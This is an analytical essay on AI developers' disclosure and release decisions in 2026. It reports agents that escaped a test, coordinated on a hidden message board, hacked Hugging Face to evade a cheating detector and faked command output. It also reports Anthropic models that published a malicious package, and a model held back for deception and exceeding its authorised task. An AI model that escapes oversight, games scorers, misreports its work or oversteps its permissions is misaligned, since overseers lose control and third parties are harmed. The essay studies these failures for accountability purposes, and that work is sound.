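If the model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and recognises 80% of tests, the testers will see a rate of only 1%. The same correction applies when they see no misbehaviour at all. In 300 ordinary trials, a clean result gives an upper bound of about 1%. When the model recognises some of the tests, the bound becomes:

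*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

For 300 trials, that is 5% if the model recognises 80% of them and 20% if it recognises 95%. If it recognises every one, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. Testers can't apply the formula directly because they don't know *r*. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

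A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have been more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had mistakenly written the same thing in the original incident, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it would behave well outside one.

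### What OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack left out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it, and admitted this publicly the next day. According to CBS News's summary, OpenAI said the models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face.

The fuller account came out in stages. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had been using a secret message board to plan together, and that agents had used such boards during training since May. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, in which it admitted that monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also conceded that "some early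 signals" could have led to a faster response. According to Casar, one of those signals came in late May, when a team noticed the agents' unauthorised communication but nobody escalated it.

OpenAI made its first statement only a day after learning of its role, so it would be unfair to assume that it suppressed everything the statement left out. Still, someone who stopped reading in July would have thought the escape lasted a few days, when a related problem had been visible inside the company for about seven weeks.

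The August report still had gaps. OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents and all the real messages its staff had shown at the conference. Forlini asked about the missing instructions and got no reply. Hugging Face's account was a few pages shorter but contained code and evidence from its systems.

Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate 91-page report the same day. It found that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for a test called ExploitGym worked, because they worried that it would notice their cheating. Press accounts had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate those within hours. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning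 and collaboration*, adds that agents faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes that the researchers saw were obvious trial runs, and the researchers found no case in which an agent had managed to edit the original transcripts, which were their main evidence.

METR and Redwood hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and hadn't agreed to check it, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other, even though they appeared on the same day and described the same attack. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. This left out the message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also left out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly.

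The investigation therefore left out some of the most important questions for a regulator. Members of Congress had cited a report that monitoring was disconnected during some earlier tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. METR and Redwood could not have settled whether this was true under the terms of their investigation. Rep. Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope", according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

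OpenAI did give the researchers the models' unedited reasoning, and they took no payment. Greenblatt called this an excellent precedent. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

### What Anthropic told Congress

Anthropic's own incidents took place in hacking exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a target machine. The company told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could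 reach was simulated.

Twenty-two members of Congress asked Anthropic for more information on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. The reply called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", as quoted in a list of complaints by AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces.

Anthropic moved away from that position within a week. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

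By then it had tested those claims. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of the model, without the hours of work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

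Anthropic withdrew its interpretation of the incidents but not the facts in the letter. According to Casar's quotations from the letter, Anthropic had already acknowledged that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be an attack if the internet was real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic included the most damaging evidence in the letter but diluted it by telling Congress, in an adjacent sentence, not to draw the obvious conclusion from it.

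The sentence might be correct if read narrowly, since Anthropic still reports no sign that the models had goals beyond the tasks it gave them. But few readers would have expected the company to announce two alignment problems seven days later. Anthropic had started its follow-up experiments by the time it replied, but Casar complained that it shared very little about the results, so it is hard to tell how much the people who wrote the letter knew. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

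The letter also didn't answer Casar's questions about how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three break-ins. There had been a fourth. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch in which models also had internet access. The company found that batch in August while gathering material for METR. It hasn't made clear whether it knew about the fourth break-in when it replied to Congress.

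Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported in September that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording did not rule out milder ones. Later that month it found more cases, some on American government websites, where Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have, bypassed access restrictions or exploited basic software flaws. Anthropic told the public in October that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

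### Weak arguments for a conclusion that METR accepted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and argued in a report on sabotage that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report in March. The reviewers thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that several steps in the argument were weak without more analysis and experiments.

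They objected mainly to the alignment tests, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. They also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more.

In its May review, METR was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a staff survey that METR (2026) thought was too small, with questions that were too coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had considered the danger of a model that fully automated AI research, but not of one that greatly accelerated the work before it could do all of it.

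Anthropic then changed the section. In its updated assessment (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*), METR still thought that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original, so readers can see what Anthropic wrote before the reviewers commented.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic on both risks. It called the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research very low. It relied mainly on evidence that wasn't in the reports. By March the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. By May METR had also tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research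 if it had had only the report.

Most of this extra evidence came after the release. It gives good reason to think the risk turned out to be low, but Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when deciding to release the model. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, the same weeks of public use would have revealed the danger by harming people.

The lack of incidents was also less certain than it looked. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, months after both reviews. METR's statement about public use remains correct, because the break-in happened during a test and involved an unfinished version. But the sabotage review was about this kind of behaviour, and a reviewer who had known of it in March might have been less reassured.

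### How much credit do developers deserve for bad news?

Developers do disclose some unfavourable evidence. Anthropic voluntarily reported its models' first three break-ins, which nobody outside the company had linked to it. The disclosure led to headlines such as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press). Most of this section's criticism of Anthropic's record relies mainly on the company's own admissions. Anthropic also conceded that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which a company interested only in its reputation would have left out.

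Other disclosures were less voluntary. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic started searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's admission, and the Philadelphia police published their account of the false tip a few hours before the company did. The developers still added details that nobody else had, but they didn't decide whether the public would hear about the incidents.

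Publishing bad news can also serve a developer's interests. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggest that the two companies were using public warnings to shape future rules and to appear careful before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI. Self-interest explains speeches about future dangers more convincingly than it explains incident reports, because a company preparing to sell shares gains little by admitting that its model lied to homicide detectives.

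Counting admitted incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because those that search hardest find the most. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. If break-ins were as common in another developer's runs but it checked only 1,000 chosen at random, it would have a 96% chance of finding none. It could then truthfully report that it knew of no break-ins, and many readers would think its models safer than Anthropic's.

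A candid system card doesn't guarantee a cautious release decision either. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi thought the card for OpenAI's Astra model was "screaming that things are horribly wrong" for anyone prepared to notice. OpenAI launched the model anyway. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the Astra card, later resigned, saying that the companies building AI weren't being nearly careful enough.

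## What is known about how AI developers decide to release or hold?

Developers publish long reports on what their tests found, but they say much less about who argued for or against a release and what settled the matter. Some of the best evidence is sworn testimony about events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. For later decisions, outsiders mostly have company statements and press reports, and some of the press reports rely on unnamed sources.

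### The model that supposedly didn't need a review

In 2023 an internal OpenAI panel, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, has testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her the legal department had exempted one model from this review. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati also testified that she had the model reviewed anyway. Lawyers played her recorded testimony in court on 6 May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

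Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, because a witness who lies can go to prison. But Murati's answer supports a weaker claim than some of the headlines made. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Altman lied to Murati. The lawyer's question, which Peters quotes, was whether Altman had told the truth "as you understand it". Murati's answer shows that she thought the statement was false, but not whether Altman knew that or had misunderstood his lawyers. Murati also now runs a competing AI company, and her relationship with Altman had soured before she left OpenAI.

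Other details come only from the press. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Reports disagree about whom Murati accused in her testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) says she accused Altman of "creating chaos" among executives, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she accused Musk. The Khaleej Times version is more likely, since she was describing her time working under Altman.

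If her account is right, the episode shows a weakness of all review panels, since they can stop only the models they review. Suppose a panel catches 80% of the unsafe models it reviews. If one unsafe model in ten skips review, the panel catches 72% of all unsafe models. If half skip it, perhaps because managers seek exemptions for the models most likely to cause delays, the panel catches only 40%. Its records would look equally good in both cases, because they list only the models it reviewed.

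### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, alleges that the board heard that three features of GPT-4 had passed a safety review, when only one had. A related allegation is that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the required approval. The TechCrunch article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023.

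The three features show how little a board may learn from a favourable answer. A director who hears that reviewers have approved everything has no reason to ask what they found. To check the answer, she would have to ask to see the approval for each feature, which requires some distrust of the person answering.

Toner's sworn video testimony was more general. She said that no single event had led to the firing, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever helped to remove Altman but then signed a letter asking for him back. He said he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signing doesn't mean that he had come to think the memo was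 wrong.

Altman rejected this picture of him when he testified on 12 May, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This was also sworn testimony, but it was a general denial that didn't explain what he told Murati or why. OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor. Its lawyers also got one witness to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Even if she is right, OpenAI could still have skipped a review.

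The verdict didn't settle any of this. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Even if the jury had reached the merits, it could have decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, as Musk claimed, without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati about a safety review.

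### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has published much more about its decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had to judge whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold in its policy at the time. Most of the automated tests for this had become too easy for the model. In one, it sped up computer code 427-fold, above the test's threshold of 300-fold. Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer rule out this capability and relied mainly on a survey of its own technical staff.

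The survey's 16 participants were to say yes if they thought it more than 50% likely that improvements to the software around the model could, within three months, make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

| First answer | Employees |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card therefore gives the result as none out of 16. METR later established that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 who thought it unlikely and one whose view was unclear.

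Anthropic had a reason to question those five, because some of their other answers were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as their doubts that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. The blogger thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes.

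Following up on only one kind of answer biases the count, even if nobody is pressured to change their answer. Suppose that eight of 16 employees would say yes on reflection and eight would say no, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is eight to eight. If the company follows up only with those who said yes, it corrects the two mistaken yeses but not the two mistaken noes, so the final count is six yes and ten no. At Anthropic, hardly any of the five employees who said yes kept that answer after follow-up, which suggests that the question was confusing. Some of the 11 who said no may have been confused as well, but the published account describes follow-up only with the five.

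A bigger problem was that the lowest answer option, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. There would have been no yeses whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 1% or at 45%. A company can reasonably ignore a 1% chance, but 45% is far too high to rule something out. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and none had said yes, up to about 17% of its technical staff could still have disagreed. But the selection wasn't random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the models' heaviest users, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure jobs. That may have made the group more representative, but people who use a model less also know less about its limits, and METR especially distrusted their guesses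 about how much better it could become. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers in the survey would count against the model, saying only that it would expect "many" from a model that had crossed the threshold. Thezvi asked how many it would have taken, and nobody outside the company can say. Without a set criterion for holding the release, the people reading the survey could decide what the results meant after seeing them.

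The survey did produce useful evidence, mostly in the comments. Employees said that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks by itself and to weigh the organisation's priorities, both specific weaknesses that could be tested. Their median estimate of the productivity gain from using the model was 100%. Half of them therefore thought it had at least doubled their output, yet none counted as a yes on whether it could replace a junior colleague. A survey like this can show where a model falls short in daily work, but not that the chance of crossing a threshold is small.

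### Would a different answer have stopped Opus 4.6?

A finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold would probably not have delayed its release for long. Anthropic's policy at the time required a certain level of security for such a model, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to write that argument anyway because it was in a "gray zone", and promised to publish it shortly after the launch. The main extra step would therefore have been finishing the argument before the launch.

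Critics considered the matter more serious. Thezvi quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as calling the use of the survey "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy. Barnett thought that policy would probably have required a temporary halt in development. Thezvi found it plausible that Opus 4.6 was just short of the threshold, but argued that a 10% chance of having crossed it should have been enough to trigger the precautions. That would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to treat the model as safe.

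Anthropic also changed a criterion for biological weapons. In one trial, experts used the model to write instructions for recreating a virus, and graders counted the critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be considerably more capable to trigger the warning. The experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change made no difference this time, but a future model with an average of 3 would trigger the warning only under the old threshold.

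The decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had a report from the testing teams and a critique of it by a separate internal team. The model had helped to prepare the evidence they relied on. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests and analyse the results "under time pressure", but did not consider this a significant risk for this model.

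### Who can stop a release now?

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the same two officers still make the decision, and they need approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust only in special cases. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee more independence in 2024. The company said then that the committee could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. In November 2026 OpenAI said the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company's safety decisions.

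A power to delay a release is weaker than a power to approve it. A release that needs a committee's approval cannot go ahead if the committee does nothing, but one that the committee can only delay will go ahead unless its members learn of a problem in time. OpenAI's committee can only delay releases, and Anthropic's board and trust normally receive the risk report after the executives have decided. At both companies, the final safeguard therefore works only if someone tells the directors about problems. Toner alleges that this did not happen with GPT-4.

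Directors who use that power can also lose their seats. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, the strongest step available to it. Staff and Microsoft, a major investor, objected, and he was back within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove him, lost their seats. A director who remembers this may hesitate to block a release that most of the staff and investors want, even if the rules allow it.

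Neither company appears to have published a vote count or a dissenting opinion for any model. Dissent may circulate internally, but the public can't tell whether a recommendation was unanimous or passed by a single vote, or whether anyone who objected had run the tests.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Developers sometimes decide against a normal release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access. Anthropic said the deciding evidence was the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, which would be as useful to criminals as to people defending a network. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) treated one developer's refusal to release a powerful new model as one of the most important facts of the previous 60 days.

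Anthropic probably decided to restrict Mythos Preview by judgement rather than by rule. As of February, its policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability. Opus 4.6 had by then scored nearly 100% on one set of hacking tests and saturated the rest, so Anthropic said it could no longer use them to track progress. It still released Opus 4.6 to everyone, then restricted Mythos Preview, its next major model, two months later. Mythos Preview was more capable, which may fully justify the difference. But Anthropic had published no numerical cutoff that separated the two models, and a less cautious executive could have read the evidence differently without breaking any rule.

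Anthropic restricted access to the model without an order from a regulator. The policy gives such decisions to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the company doesn't appear to have said whether anyone argued for a wider release or a complete hold. Restricting access was a compromise between the two that kept the model away from most potential attackers and let defenders use it, but the model was still running at Anthropic and its partners.

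### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's hold in September 2026 was stricter and had a different cause. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

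Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, so these reasons come from the company as well as the press. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These accounts don't show whether Jain's team, the advisory group or Altman made the final decision.

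The most useful missing fact for judging OpenAI's standards is where it set the bar. Suppose the predecessor misreported its actions in 2% of tests and GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 5% (both figures are invented). Since OpenAI released the first and held the second, readers would know that its limit was between those rates and could check the next model against it. Without the rates, "didn't quite meet the bar" could mean a small shortfall from a strict standard or a larger one from a lenient standard.

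The tests may not have been the only reason for the hold. OpenAI was already dealing with other incidents, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) gives those dates. Altman had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. A company in that position has more reason to treat a borderline result as a failure. Without these events, the same result might have led to a release with a warning in the system card, though this is speculation.

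OpenAI has also held back work during training. In August it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Pausing training prevents some dangers that delaying a release doesn't, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before they had been released. In November the company said it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

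These holds show that unfavourable evidence can stop a release even when delay is expensive. Outsiders can't tell from these cases how often that happens, because they hear about a hold only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. A developer may have quietly postponed several other models, or released several with equally bad results.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third option discussed was to keep future models for internal use.

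The employees worried that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting around safety restrictions. They also worried that these models reveal less of their reasoning, and that some have written misleading explanations that seem meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If both are true, the tests that developers use to decide on releases are becoming less reliable as the decisions become more serious. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

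The Axios report doesn't name its sources, so readers can't check how senior they are or whether they worked on the models in question. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the argument is going on inside the companies, but not how many employees hold each view, since the companies have thousands of staff and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's survey had the opposite weakness, because the company chose whom to ask and questioned only the answers it found surprising.

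Some AI company employees had already spoken publicly under their own names. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for regulating the pace of AI development, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

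Amodei signed that letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so concern isn't limited to staff. Several employees nonetheless told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared that the executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios included no response from the executives to that charge.

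Both companies replied to the wider report. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model isn't safe just because the public can't use it, and that the company might delay or withhold one "even when it costs us". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company said it would stop releasing models.

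## Which safeguards keep unfavourable evidence in front of the people who decide?

Most safeguards address one fault and do little about the others. For example, if a team has to list its tests in advance, a committee can see that a result is missing, but the team can still hide a bad result in an average. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few safeguards, mostly in medicine and psychology. The evidence for the rest comes from case histories and simple models.

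| Safeguard | Main fault it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Suppression | Comparisons of published studies, with mixed results |
| Stopping rules | Delay | Known error rates, and trials that stopped early |
| Independent technical authority | Easy waivers | Case histories |
| Recorded dissent | One-sided votes | Case histories and models |
| Access to raw results | Dilution | Mostly models |

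### Listing the tests in advance

Researchers register a trial by putting its plan, including the main outcome they intend to measure, in a public database. Anyone can then see if the trial was never published, or if the published main outcome differs from the planned one.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

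Registration could plausibly have caused much of this drop. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the trials could have looked successful, as before.

But other things also changed around 2000. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. More than half of the earlier trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list had an indirect main outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. A drug can improve these without preventing heart attacks. The shift away from indirect outcomes doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because successes still fell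 from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

The timing also makes the effect of registration harder to judge. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before the public registry opened in 2000, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. They could still commit to an outcome before seeing the results, but this is a weaker safeguard than committing at the start. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

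Psychologists have tried a stricter safeguard called a "registered report", in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary studies. Some of this gap may be because researchers chose the format for ideas they already doubted.

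Registration without the journal's commitment to publish may achieve much less. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered and found no clear difference in the share of positive results. Perhaps authors with a registered plan still felt they needed an exciting result to get published. If so, a release committee should ask for a list of tests and also commit in advance to what it will do if one of them goes badly. Nobody seems to have tested this in a company.

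Registration also depends on enforcement. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015. Registered trials can still report late. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, the median time to post results on the American registry fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. The 2020 figure may be too low, because the slowest trials may not have posted results yet.

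### Deciding in advance when to stop

Many large medical trials have a monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. The researchers and the sponsor normally don't see these interim results. The committee meets on dates fixed in advance and compares the results with a written stopping rule.

The rule has to allow for repeated checks. If a committee looked at the data five times and stopped whenever a difference was significant at the usual 5% level, it would wrongly stop about 14% of trials of a treatment that did nothing. A common solution, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks. With five checks, the committee stops at the first one only for a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last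 check, the standard is close to the usual 5%. Committees often stop for harm on weaker evidence than they require to stop for benefit.

In 2002 such a rule helped end a large American trial of combined hormone therapy, which doctors were already prescribing to millions of women after the menopause. The researchers had planned to follow participants for about eight and a half years, but after a little over five, the breast cancer results crossed the boundary set for that harm. A combined index also suggested that the treatment did more harm than good overall. The committee recommended stopping, and the sponsor agreed.

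Without the rule, the sponsor could have asked for another year of data, and it would have been hard to say why that was unreasonable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no such fixed rule at Davis-Besse and negotiated a date instead. Merck had no monitoring committee for its longer Alzheimer's trial.

A stopping rule covers only the harms its writers anticipated, and the sponsor can usually reject the committee's advice. An AI developer could still adopt the useful parts by sending interim results on fixed dates to people outside the release team, and by automatically pausing the release if a result crosses the stopping threshold.

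### Engineers who don't answer for the schedule

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager could then no longer waive his own launch constraint, as Lawrence Mulloy had done six times in a row.

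NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer and later shared it with senior engineers at its field centres, who can take a disagreement to managers above the project manager. It also adopted a formal dissent procedure, in which both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and send these to the next level of management.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break away from parts of its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, listened to them but overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor had put their objections on record but accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

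The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew who objected and why.

It is hard to tell whether these reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights after Columbia, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that was about 68%. The dissent procedure also didn't prevent the mistrust that investigators found in the Starliner programme. And an independent review is of little use if the reviewer doesn't read the evidence, as happened with the Nimrod.

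An easier reform is to have committee members write down their votes and reasons before they discuss the case, so that nobody simply follows earlier votes. Real committees would probably gain less from this than the committee in the voting model described earlier, because their members share much of their evidence.

### Reading the right logs

Committee members who distrust a summary can read some of the raw results themselves, but their choice of results affects what they are likely to find. In the hypothetical network test from the beginning, the AI agent tried to escape in 7 of 195 trials, all of them among the 40 longest tasks. A member who opens ten logs at random from all 195 has about a 31% chance of finding an escape attempt, compared with about 89% if she picks ten at random from the 40 longest tasks. Reviewers should therefore ask which conditions are most severe, then choose their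 own sample.

Outsiders often can't check a published score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 100,000 AI test results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Outside testers were somewhat better than developers at supplying these details. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. These figures cover public reports of all kinds of tests, and a developer's own committee may have far more information.

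### What the law requires from AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and states how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain why and keep the original for five years.

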